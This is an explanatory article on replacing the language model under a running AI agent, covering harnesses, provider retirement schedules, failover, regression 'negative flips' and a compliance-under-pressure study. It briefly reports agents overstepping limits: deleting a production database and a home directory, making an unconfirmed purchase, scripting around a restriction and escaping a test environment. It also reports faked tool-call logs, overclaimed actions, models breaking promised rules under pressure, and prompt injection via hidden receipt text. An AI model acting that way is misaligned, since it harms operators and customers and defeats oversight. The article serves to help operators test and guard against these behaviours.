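# Replacing the Model in a Running AI Agent Safely

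## What does it mean to change the model under a running agent?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, tools, instructions and stored records that let it carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Companies use agents to write code, deal with customers and process documents. An agent may stay in service for months or years, longer than the model inside it, because model providers release new versions every few months and withdraw old ones. The organisation that runs the agent, its operator, then has to replace the model while the work goes on. Operators typically load the same instructions and memories onto the new model and assume that the agent will behave as before. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* and found that it held for one of three pairs of models.

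In an invented example, an online retailer runs an agent that handles 10,000 refund tasks a day. For each task, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy, and then pays the refund, declines it or passes the case to an employee. It keeps a memory of every customer, including past complaints and any promises the retailer made. It may pay refunds of less than $200 on its own, but larger ones need an employee's approval. About once in 5,000 tasks, it makes an unauthorised refund, meaning one that the retailer's rules do not allow, such as a refund on an order outside the return period or to somebody who never proved their identity. The retailer has decided to accept these errors, which come to about two a day, or 730 a year.

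### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in and produces text. When the refund agent "looks up an order", the model has only written a line that names a tool and an order number. The harness, the software around the model, reads that line, runs the lookup and puts the result into the next prompt. This loop repeats until the task ends. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines the harness by four elements: this loop, an interface to tools, management of what enters and leaves the model's limited window of text, and controls such as limits and checks. The harness has a large effect on results. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a test of 50 mobile-programming tasks on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another.

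Tools give the agent access to other systems, here an order database, a payment service and email. Permissions determine which tool calls run automatically, which need a person's approval and which never run. A sandbox is a technical boundary that limits which files, networks and programs the agent can access. Gertler and colleagues distinguish permissions from the sandbox because either can fail while the other still works. An agent can delete files without authority inside an intact sandbox, and approval rules cannot contain a program that has already escaped its sandbox.

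An agent's external state is everything it carries outside the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does). It consists of the agent's persona, standing rules, memories and task records. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a model without external state has to keep its past experience and half-finished work in a prompt that disappears, which becomes unstable and expensive once a task runs over several sessions. The refund agent's external state includes the customer memory, the returns policy as written in its instructions, and the list of open cases. People and programs outside the agent, called monitors, watch its records and raise an alarm when something looks wrong.

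Kang and colleagues write an agent as

A = (M, Σ, P)

where M is the model, Σ (sigma) the external state and P the interaction protocol: how the harness specifies the task, formats the prompt and frames the situation. A model change replaces M with M′ and gives A′ = (M′, Σ, P). The operator expects Σ and P to go on working, along with the tools, permissions and monitors, which the formula leaves out. Behavioural drift is then any difference between A and A′ that exceeds the variation between repeated runs of A. The notation separates claims that are easy to run together. A new model may perform well, and the standing rules may improve its performance, and the agent may still behave differently from the one the operator approved. Only a comparison of A with A′ can rule that out.

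In practice, the model is hard to separate from the rest of the agent. Providers train some models with particular harnesses, as Gertler and colleagues point out, and OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide advises developers that different types of model may need different prompts. Harnesses also accumulate workarounds for the current model's weaknesses. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents, one of whom described such workarounds as "shackles" once a stronger model arrived. An operator who holds P fixed therefore isolates the effect of changing the model, but may not see the new model at its best. Rewriting the prompts for the new model may improve its work, but it changes two things at once.

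M can change without any action by the agent's operator if the agent calls it through an alias, a name that the provider can point at a newer model version. A snapshot is a fixed version, but its behaviour can still vary slightly. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a model's identifier stay constant, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, which occasionally produces small differences in behaviour.

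### Why a model is not a software library

Programmers often replace parts of running systems, and they have conventions for doing so. Under semantic versioning, the first number in a library's version must go up when a release breaks programs that worked with the previous one. In its *API Overview*, OpenAI says it follows this convention for its client libraries, and tells developers to expect model behaviour to change between snapshots.

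The convention works for libraries because a library has a specification, a statement of what each function does with each kind of input. Nobody has such a statement for a language model, so the retailer cannot look up how the successor treats a customer who is angry, partly right and four days past the deadline. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) observes that providers publish release notes but rarely disclose which behaviours have got worse. Developers have to infer the effects of an update after it arrives.

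Outputs also vary between runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on 15 models the same tasks five times each. Where the provider allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in word choice, to zero. Results still differed, because rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers can change which word is chosen when two are almost equally likely. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. The average score across tasks was low for every model. A single case in which the incumbent paid and the successor declined is therefore weak evidence that the two models differ,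 because the incumbent might have declined on a second attempt.

A faulty library often crashes or returns an error that a test can catch, but a faulty agent may complete a valid transaction that nobody wanted. Reinstalling the old model does not undo what the agent did. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database against its instructions, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

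### What "keeping the agent safe" means

An operator can check whether its agent stays within its permissions, follows its rules under pressure, resists instructions hidden in documents, reports its actions truthfully and remains visible to its monitors, but not whether the model is safe in general. As a working definition, a model change keeps the agent safe if the agent still meets the operator's minimum standard on all five afterwards.

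Permission checks should count attempted breaches as well as successful ones. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) includes both prohibited actions attempted and prohibited actions blocked among its standard measures. If the incumbent tries to pay a refund above the limit three times a week and the successor tries forty times, and the payment system stops every attempt, the retailer loses nothing but now relies much more on that one safeguard.

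Behavior under pressure needs a different kind of test, because a model's stated commitments are a poor guide to its actions. Kang and colleagues first asked each agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave it a case to decide, then pushed back against its decision. All three models expressed strong commitment to the rules in every run, but each broke them in some runs. A test for the refund agent would have a customer plead, threaten or cite a manager's approval, and record whether the agent issued the refund.

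In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a customer could attach a receipt with an instruction in white type to approve the claim. Gertler and colleagues describe a reported flaw in a link between the code editor Cursor and the database service Supabase, where text from an ordinary user passed through the same channel as trusted commands and could take effect with the agent's authority. Operators can put hidden instructions in test documents and count how often the agent obeys them.

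It is fairly easy to check whether an agent reports its actions truthfully. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes hallucination, which has to be judged against the input or facts about the world, from overclaiming, which can be judged against the agent's own tool records. If the payment service returned an error and the agent told the customer that the refund was on its way, a simple program can find the mismatch. Inaccurate self-reports are common. The paper cites a count by Tang and colleagues in which they made up nearly 23% of the misbehaviour found in 20,574 coding sessions.

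All these checks assume that the records match what happened. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke out of their test environment. An independent investigation that Gertler and colleagues cite later found that roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined contained small-scale faking of tool calls, where the recorded commands differed from the ones that ran. A monitor can also miss problems when nothing is faked. If the retailer's alarm searches for phrases that the old model tends to use before it bends a rule, a new model that words things differently may never set it off.

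The operator should keep these measures separate, since an average can hide the one that matters. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score as 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity (at most 1). If every unauthorised refund has the maximum severity, the refund agent scores 0.9998, and a successor that makes five times as many scores 0.9990. The two scores would look identical on a chart, but the retailer would go from two unauthorised refunds a day to ten. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation in their customer-service tests. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score because they worry that good averages would hide rare disasters.

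This idea of safety is deliberately narrow. An agent could pass every check and still pursue aims its operator would reject, in situations no test covered.

### Safeguards in the model and safeguards around it

Some of the refund agent's good conduct comes from the model's training, which makes it tend to follow instructions, refuse fraud and distrust odd commands in a receipt. When the successor replaces the incumbent, it brings its own version of these tendencies. The written rule "never refund an order after 30 days" belongs to Σ and survives the change word for word, but it works only to the extent that the model follows it. Gertler and colleagues therefore classify such rules as context for the model rather than enforced permissions. One agent developer told Lyu and colleagues that several thousand sub-agents lost their instructions when their context overflowed and deleted a user's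 home directory. In the accompanying survey of 80 practitioners, 80.8% rated it effective to enforce high-risk limits below the level of the prompt.

The retailer's $200 limit can be enforced at that lower level. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, published almost the same rule as a sample in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* in December 2025. A gateway between the agent and the payment tool intercepts each call and lets it through only if the caller has the role "refund-agent" and the amount is below $200. The check is ordinary program logic, so it gives the same result whichever model wrote the request. With such a gateway, the two unauthorised refunds a day cost the retailer less than $400 a day, provided each is a single payment.

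The sample rule tests one call at a time, so a successor model that split a $600 claim into four payments of $150 would satisfy it each time. The rule also does not test whether the customer deserved the money, so the model must still judge that. AWS states that the gateway governs only the traffic that passes through it, so a second route to the payment service would bypass the limit.

A safeguard outside the model can also depend on the model in ways a system diagram does not show, because it has only ever had to restrain the current one. One builder told Lyu and colleagues about an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability and bypassed a restriction on broadcasting messages. A more capable model may find gaps that its predecessor never looked for, so external controls need testing against the new model even if their code has not changed. The operator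 should also find out which safeguards belong to the provider. Anthropic, for example, counts safety classifiers as part of its serving infrastructure. These are outside the model, but the operator does not control them and loses them when switching to another provider.

### The stages of a migration

In a full migration, the team inventories the agent's parts, chooses a successor model, adapts the prompts and harness, transfers the memory, and decides what to do with unfinished tasks. It then runs behavioural and security tests, replays recorded work, and tries the new model in a shadow deployment. After approval, the team runs a canary deployment, makes the full switch, watches the agent closely while ready to roll back, and finally retires the old model. In *Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment*, AWS recommends a shorter sequence for any change to an agent: build,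 behavioural evaluation, security scan and staged release, with automatic rollback that the team has already rehearsed.

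## Why do operators change models, and how much choice do they have?

An operator may move its agent to a newer model because the new one is better or cheaper. It may have to leave an old model because the provider is retiring it on a published date, or it may lose a model overnight, for instance through a government order. The model can also change while its name stays the same, and the operator may not notice. The retailer can put its refund agent through the whole sequence of tests at its own pace only when it chooses to upgrade.

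Operators usually upgrade by choice, to get better work or pay less. In July 2026, Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash at a lower price than Gemini 3.5 Flash and said it had addressed developers' complaints about wordy output. New models can also come with new conditions. GitHub (2026) added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to its coding assistant Copilot on 9 June. It told customers that, unlike the other Claude models in Copilot, this one required data retention so that Anthropic's safety classifiers could work. A retailer that has promised customers that no outside company will keep their messages would have to reject the model or change the promise.

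### Retirement dates and notice

Anthropic retires old models because it needs the computing capacity for new ones, according to its *Model deprecations*. Providers usually retire a model in two steps. They first deprecate it, which means announcing the shutdown while the model still works, and later shut it down. The table compares the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft (for its Azure cloud) and DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company that resells access to models and sets out its terms in its *Model Support Policy*.

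| Platform | Minimum notice | Requests after the end date | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Fail | GPT-5: notice 11 June 2026, shutdown 11 December 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Fail | Claude Opus 4.5: notice 23 November 2026, retirement 22 January 2027 |
| Microsoft Azure | End date known at launch, normally 18 months ahead; reminder 60 days before | Fail or go to a successor, depending on the deployment and its settings | Two GPT-4o versions: automatic move to GPT-5.1 on 31 March 2026 |
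| Google Gemini API | No general minimum in the release notes | Fail or go to a successor, as Google decides | Gemini 2.0 Flash: notice 18 February 2026, shutdown 1 June 2026 |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days | Fail | OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini: end of support 26 October 2026 |

These minimums are not guaranteed. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons, and on 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although its policy is to give at least six for generally available models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no reason. Microsoft also reserves the right to retire models in an emergency, and it refuses all requests for extensions. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, so a large operator may be able to pay for extra time when a small one cannot.

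The platform that the agent calls sets the retirement date that matters to the operator. In the schedule that Microsoft published for Azure as of June 2026, GPT-5 remains available until 6 February 2027, eight weeks longer than at OpenAI, while GPT-4.1 ends on 14 October 2026, three months earlier than at OpenAI. On 31 July, GitHub (2026) announced that it would drop Claude Opus 4.6 from Copilot on 1 September, although Anthropic will serve that model until at least 5 February 2027.

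Providers can also block new customers from using a model before they retire it. Azure does this 12 months after a model's launch, and it treats each subscription as a separate customer, even within one company. A retailer that opens a new subscription for its migration tests may therefore be unable to run its current model there. Google Cloud blocks new access one month before retirement.

### The shutdown of 23 October 2026

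On 22 April 2026, OpenAI announced its largest model retirement of the year. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) counts 17 model identifiers, 11 for base models and six for fine-tuned ones. The base models included GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini. The list also included the GPT-4o snapshot of 13 May 2024, so operators who had pinned it (written its full dated name into their configuration to keep the model from changing) also had to move.

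Operators of fine-tuned models lost more. Fine-tuning is extra training on an operator's own examples, and it stores the resulting behaviour in the model's weights. The tuned versions were retired along with the models they were built on, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed ordinary base models as replacements, with GPT-5.4 mini replacing a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.5 replacing a tuned GPT-4. An operator would have to train again to get the trained behaviour back, but OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Since 2 July 2026 it has accepted new training jobs only from organisations that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 it will accept none. In the notation of the previous section, the retailer would have to move what it had taught M into Σ as written rules and examples, which the successor might not follow.

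Microsoft's June schedule lets Azure customers run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 until October 2027, a year after the base model retires on Azure, whereas OpenAI ends them on 14 January 2027.

### When the old name leads to a new model

If a request to a retired model fails, the agent stops and somebody finds out, but Google increasingly sends such requests to a newer model instead. On 8 October 2026 it announced that requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash now went to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been on general release for eight weeks. On 1 December Google began answering requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements. Google gave operators 29 days' notice of that change and warned that it would break some existing code, for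 example through new checks on tool calls. Operators can see when such a change breaks their agent, but otherwise the agent will keep running on a model they have never tested.

Azure lets many customers set a deployment to upgrade when a new default version appears, to upgrade only when the current version expires, or never to upgrade, in which case the deployment stops working when its version is retired. The last setting is the safest for the refund agent. Customers would wait for their refunds while an employee dealt with the failure, but no untested model would pay out money. An agent that summarises internal meetings might reasonably use the first setting, since a slightly different summary does less harm than no summary.

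Aliases produce the same kind of change by design. Google pointed the alias "gemini-flash-latest" at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, so an agent that used it changed models twice in four months without any edit to its code. Using an alias does not avoid retirement either. In the OpenAI forum thread *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether switching from the dated GPT-5 mini snapshot to its short name would count as a migration. Another replied that the short name only points to the dated model. OpenAI is shutting down both on the same day.

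### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the Commerce Department had used its export-control powers. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but disputed that the finding justified a recall. Its other models stayed available.

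The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reported that running sessions began failing while new requests quietly fell back to a substitute. GitHub suspended Fable 5 across Copilot the same day and noted that Claude Opus 4.8 and other models still worked. Cosmic, a content-management company whose customers run agents on its platform, automatically switched every agent that used Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* reports no downtime and no work for customers. That is good for availability, but customers' agents changed models without a test or a decision by the people responsible for them.

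The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access on 1 July (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cosmic left the agents on Opus 4.8 unless customers changed the setting themselves, so the emergency substitute could become permanent if customers did nothing. Anthropic had also added safety guardrails to satisfy the government, so an agent that returned to Fable 5 in July could encounter refusals it had not encountered in June.

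Gartner, a business research firm, called this the first time a government had blocked access to a live foundation model, and advised companies to build systems that do not depend on one model. Following that advice keeps an agent running, but the operator also has to test the substitute model before an emergency to keep the agent's work acceptable.

### Two models on one task

A model change can affect only part of an agent's work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Fable 5's safeguards pass certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the copying of models to Opus 4.8. Anthropic told Axios that it had set the safeguards cautiously and that they would also catch some legitimate work. In Anthropic's own applications, including the coding agent Claude Code, Opus 4.8 reruns the blocked request in the same conversation, the answer is labeled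 with the model's name, and the conversation then stays on Opus, according to a company statement quoted by Constellation Research. If a coding agent plans a change with Fable 5 and then opens a file of security tests, Opus 4.8 could end up finishing edits it did not plan.

How often this happens depends on the work. FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic's Fable 5 Shut Down by US Government Four Days After Public* gives two figures: fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic, and 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions, in tests by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. FoxxeLabs is a minor site, so these numbers are only a rough guide. A refund agent would seldom be asked about biological or computer viruses, but an agent that reviews code for security flaws might switch models every day.

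The label lets the operator record which model produced each step. Goldman (2026) reported that at launch Anthropic also limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research without telling users, a policy it dropped within about a day. An operator affected by this limit would have seen only that the agent did some tasks badly.

Operators also create mixed tasks through failover. The harness, or a gateway between it and the providers, sends a request to one service and, if it gets an error or no reply, sends the same request to another. The second service may run the same model. Vercel's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, for instance, lists more than one provider for that model behind a single gateway. The second service may also run a different model, as in sample code from the hosting company ModelsLab. ModelsLab notes that the prompts and the code that reads the replies can stay the same because both services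 accept the same message format. The shared format keeps the program running, but the second model may read the returns policy differently.

Even a low error rate can mix models in many tasks, because an agent calls its model many times. If each call fails over with probability f, and a task takes n calls, the chance that at least one call goes to the second model is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports that an average of 1.4% of requests failed during a four-and-a-half-hour incident on 16 July. If the refund agent made ten calls per task and sent each failed call to a second model, about 13% of its tasks would involve both models. If the fault lasted all day and the agent handled 10,000 tasks, that would be about 1,300 tasks. This estimate assumes that failures are independent. Real failures tend to come in bursts, and GitHub's failure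 rate peaked at 31%, so fewer tasks might involve both models, but those tasks would switch between them more often.

Testing each model separately does not cover these cases. If the incumbent has told a customer that a refund is coming and its next call fails, the other model must either honour or break a promise it did not make. An operator can avoid this by allowing failover only between tasks, or by pausing a task already under way until its own model returns, but both options cause delay.

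### What pinning does not fix

Changes to the system that serves a pinned model can still make its answers noticeably worse. In September 2025 Anthropic published a postmortem on three faults that had degraded Claude's answers during August and early September. A routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a much longer context window, affecting 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. A misconfiguration on other servers corrupted output, so a reply to an English question could contain Thai or Chinese characters. The third fault was in the software that selects each next word.

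Anthropic had not released new weights under the old names, and its own evaluations had missed the decline that users were reporting. Customers who had pinned a snapshot were as exposed to it as those who used an alias. A pinned name in the log is better evidence of what the agent requested than of what it received, so operators have reason to regularly rerun a small set of fixed cases on the production model, even when they aren't migrating.

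### Pin or follow

The retailer knows from watching its current model that the refund agent makes an unauthorised refund about once in 5,000 tasks. It has no such record for a successor, which is the best reason to pin the current model and switch late. An operator that adopted each of the four Flash models Google released between 19 May and 2 September 2026, from 3.5 to 3.8, would have needed four rounds of testing in 15 weeks. Keeping the same model also makes it easier to investigate a disputed decision months later, and Anthropic lists losing models for comparative research as one of the downsides of retiring them.

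Waiting can also improve the choice of successor. Ahead of GPT-5's shutdown in December, OpenAI first recommended GPT-5.5 as the replacement, then GPT-5.6 Sol by August and GPT-6.1 Sol by November. Microsoft names replacements only 90 to 120 days before retirement because, it says, an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers move. Waiting can also avoid disruption, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 did not affect operators who had stayed on Opus 4.8.

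Operators who prefer to move early argue that they will have to switch by the deadline anyway. With 60 days' notice, a team has to adapt its prompts, test the successor, run it beside the current model and switch in stages. If a serious problem appears in week seven, the team has little time to try another model, and after the retirement date it can't go back to the old one. Deadlines can also fall at busy times. The last weeks before the GPT-4o shutdown on 14 January 2027 include Christmas and New Year, when a retailer has many returns and few spare engineers. Switching to a successor can also require code changes. Digital Matters warns that GPT-6 Luna, the successor to GPT-4o, reasons before it answers by default, which can raise costs and break tool calls in older code. Anthropic's newest API version rejects the temperature setting.

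Early movers also cite safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their newer models as safer, and Anthropic said testing showed that Fable 5's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. Attackers have also had more time to study an old model. Late movers can fairly reply that the companies' claims are general, and that Anthropic's claim was about misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. These claims give the retailer little reason to expect that the new model will better resist a customer who invents a manager's approval. If the retailer's own tests show that the current model obeys instructions hidden in receipts and the new model ignores them, the argument for moving early becomes much stronger.

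Operators can resolve much of the disagreement by deciding separately when to start testing and when to switch. The retailer can keep the incumbent pinned in production and start testing when a plausible successor appears, without waiting for a retirement notice. It will spend some money testing models it never adopts, but it can choose a switching date well before the deadline and outside the holiday season, and it will have a tested substitute if the incumbent disappears overnight. On the Gemini API, where Google rerouted a model eight weeks after releasing it, an operator may not be able to delay the switch, in which case only early testing will let it try the successor before customers do.

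## How does an agent's behaviour change when only the model changes?

An operator comparing a successor model with the incumbent usually looks first at their average scores. Suppose the retailer knows the correct outcome of 1,000 past refund cases. The incumbent gets 900 of them right and the successor gets 930. The successor is better overall, but it fails on 20 cases that the incumbent got right, which are called negative flips.

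| | Successor right | Successor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Incumbent wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The successor corrected 50 old errors and introduced 20 new ones, called negative flips. The retailer has to compare the models case by case to see this, because the two totals alone are consistent with any number of negative flips from 0 to 70.

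Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) divides the flips by all cases, which gives 20/1,000, or 2%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the cases the incumbent got right, which gives 20/900, or 2.2%. The two rates differ more when the incumbent is often wrong. If it had got only 400 cases right, the same 20 flips would be 2% of all cases but 5% of the cases it got right.

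If the 1,000 cases are typical of the refund agent's 10,000 daily tasks, the new model will fail 200 tasks a day that the old one got right, and get right 500 that the old one failed. The gains don't simply cancel the losses, because employees have arranged checks for the cases where they know the old model fails, but nobody checks the cases it always got right. Echterhoff and colleagues make a similar argument about users, who learn what a model can do and how to work around its errors. They therefore also count cases where both models are wrong in different ways. Both models score zero on the retailer's 50 shared failures, but in one of them the old model might have needlessly passed the case to an employee, while the new model refunds the price of the order when no refund was owed.

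### What happens between versions

The best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On questions asking whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt told the models to think step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June its answers averaged four characters and were usually just "No". The instruction raised GPT-4's accuracy by 24 percentage points in March but by almost nothing in June. That July, OpenAI acknowledged that performance on some tasks might get worse even though most of its measures had improved, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

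AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* disputed many readers' conclusion that GPT-4 had become less capable. The original study had at first tested only prime numbers. When the critics added 500 composite numbers without small factors, the March GPT-4 called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so neither was really doing the arithmetic. A later version of the study includes 500 composites, and in it the June GPT-4 called nearly 99% of all the numbers composite, which explains its score of about one half.

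The critics distinguish capability, meaning what a model can do, from behaviour, meaning what it does with a particular prompt. They saw no evidence that capability had declined, but they agreed that a change in behaviour can break a product as badly as a loss of capability. In the code-writing test, for example, the June GPT-4 added text around its programs, so fewer of them ran without editing. The code may have been as good as before, but a harness that passed the output straight to an interpreter would have stopped working.

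Some apparent flips are only the variation between runs described earlier. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues asked the same version the same questions again, its answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. If a model gets a case right in four runs out of five, the chance that it succeeds in one run and fails in the next is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. A team that ran the incumbent twice and got this result would count a negative flip, although nothing had changed.

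In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept two prompts fixed while moving through successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. The models graded, from 0 to 3, how well a passage answered a search query, and the researchers compared these grades with human ones. One prompt asked directly for a grade. The other asked the model to rate how well the passage answered each of several set questions, and the grade was calculated from those ratings.

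Newer versions were not consistently better, and whether an upgrade helped could depend on the prompt. With the direct prompt, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with the human graders from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of queries and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. With the question-based prompt, the same move raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1% on the first set and from 50.4% to 51.4% on the second.

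When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, the negative flip rate was 28.0% with the direct prompt. Yu and colleagues describe this as a share of the old model's correct grades, but that can't be right, because it would account for a drop in agreement of less than 17 points and they report a drop of more than 20. The figure makes sense as a share of all grades, which would mean GPT-5 mini got almost half of the grades wrong that GPT-4o mini had got right.

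Smaller updates had lower flip rates. The move from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, for example, had a flip rate of 2.3% with the direct prompt. Yu and colleagues repeated one set of Gemini tests three times and found that overall accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the large changes in accuracy. Individual grades may have been less stable than overall accuracy, so some of the 2.3% may be random variation.

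Sheng and Lu tested whether an operator can predict which cases will flip. They studied five updates within families of small open-weight models. Each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points, but on a set of programming problems, every new model failed at least 8% of those the old model had solved. No signal predicted flips best on every kind of task. The old model's least confident answers were more likely to flip on multiple-choice questions, but this pattern weakened in mathematics and almost disappeared in code. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions. For code and harder mathematics, comparing the probabilities that the two models gave to the same text often helped.

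Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of three examples they describe had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, because the old model got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right. The method requires the models' internal probabilities and continued access to the old model. A retailer that uses a closed model with a retirement date can't count on either.

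Companies that train their own models can also reduce negative flips, the cases where the new model fails at something the old one got right. Echterhoff and colleagues do this by training a small add-on for the new model. Where the combined model predicts the next token correctly, training moves it towards the new model's predictions, and elsewhere it moves it towards the old model's. This reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for example in a move from Llama 1 to Llama 2. An operator that rents its model cannot do this and has to find the flips by testing.

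### One agent on three models

These studies tested models on separate questions. Kang and colleagues ran the same agent on three different models and measured how often it followed workplace rules under pressure. The models were GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all open-weight and from different developers.

The test had 96 multiple-choice items from PACT, a benchmark of compliance decisions, with the acceptable answers marked in advance. The items covered 12 regulated fields, each with four pressure conditions and two forms of instruction. The pressure conditions were no pressure, an urgent deadline, a manager's demand, and an argument that the rule was not legitimate. The instructions either only stated the rules or also explicitly ordered the agent to comply.

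The agent's external state consisted of a persona and a short memory. The persona described an assistant that takes compliance seriously and treats rules as non-negotiable. The memory described three occasions when the agent had resisted pressure to cut corners. Kang and colleagues ran each model in four conditions:

- Baseline: the model had the persona and memory.
- Reload: the researchers repeated the baseline in a fresh session, to measure ordinary variation.
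- Naked: they removed the persona and memory but kept the rules for the task.
- Anchored: they added a note telling the agent that its infrastructure had changed but its identity and values had not.

The experiment tested each item five times in each of four conditions on three models, for a total of 5,760 runs. Each run had the three steps described earlier (a promise, a decision and an objection to that decision), and a fourth model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the answers. The table gives the results after the objection. The persona effect is the baseline rate minus the naked rate, and the brackets show its 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

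| Model | Followed the rules (baseline) | Promised to follow them, then broke them | Effect of persona and memory, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.1% | 2.9% | +5.8 (+3.3 to +8.7) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.5% | 5.5% | +1.2 (−2.1 to +4.8) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.8% | 6.2% | −0.2 (−2.9 to +2.3) |

Replacing GLM with Gemma changed compliance by 3.3 points (interval 0.7 to 6.2), and replacing DeepSeek with Gemma changed it by 2.5 points (0.1 to 5.3). The difference between GLM and DeepSeek was 0.7 points (−1.8 to 3.5). Reloading the same model changed compliance by at most 0.8 points. The researchers therefore found behavioural drift in both pairs that included Gemma, but not between GLM and DeepSeek.

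Changing the model can also remove the benefit of a persona and memory. Without them, Gemma followed the rules in 91.2% of runs, less often than GLM did with them. When given both, Gemma was the most compliant of the three models. The benefit was greatest, at 10 points, when someone argued that the rule was illegitimate, although that figure comes from a small part of the data. If the retailer had written its persona for Gemma and then moved to GLM, the file would have loaded without an error but had no measurable effect. The anchoring note changed compliance by +1.5, −1.4 and −0.6 points on the three models, all within the range of chance.

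An operator might want to rely on the study more than its size justifies. It covers only three models, one benchmark and one persona, and closed models with different training may respond differently. Its multiple-choice answers do not show how an agent would act with real tools. All three models also received the same prewritten memory, whereas a working agent's memory is written largely by the model being replaced. The study does not test whether that kind of memory survives the change.

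The statistical evidence is also weaker than the main results suggest. Kang and colleagues did not adjust for the number of comparisons they made, and the interval for Gemma and DeepSeek only just excludes zero. The finding of no drift between GLM and DeepSeek is also uncertain. The judge could not classify the final decision in 80 runs, 60 of them GLM's, and the researchers excluded these. If all of GLM's unclassified baseline answers had been violations, its gap to DeepSeek would have grown from 0.7 points to between 3 and 5. The study also compares compliance rates, so it can miss differences between models that break the rules equally often but in different cases. It gives operators good reason to test each pair of models, but they should not use its percentages to predict what a different pair will do.

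### Why asking the new model proves nothing

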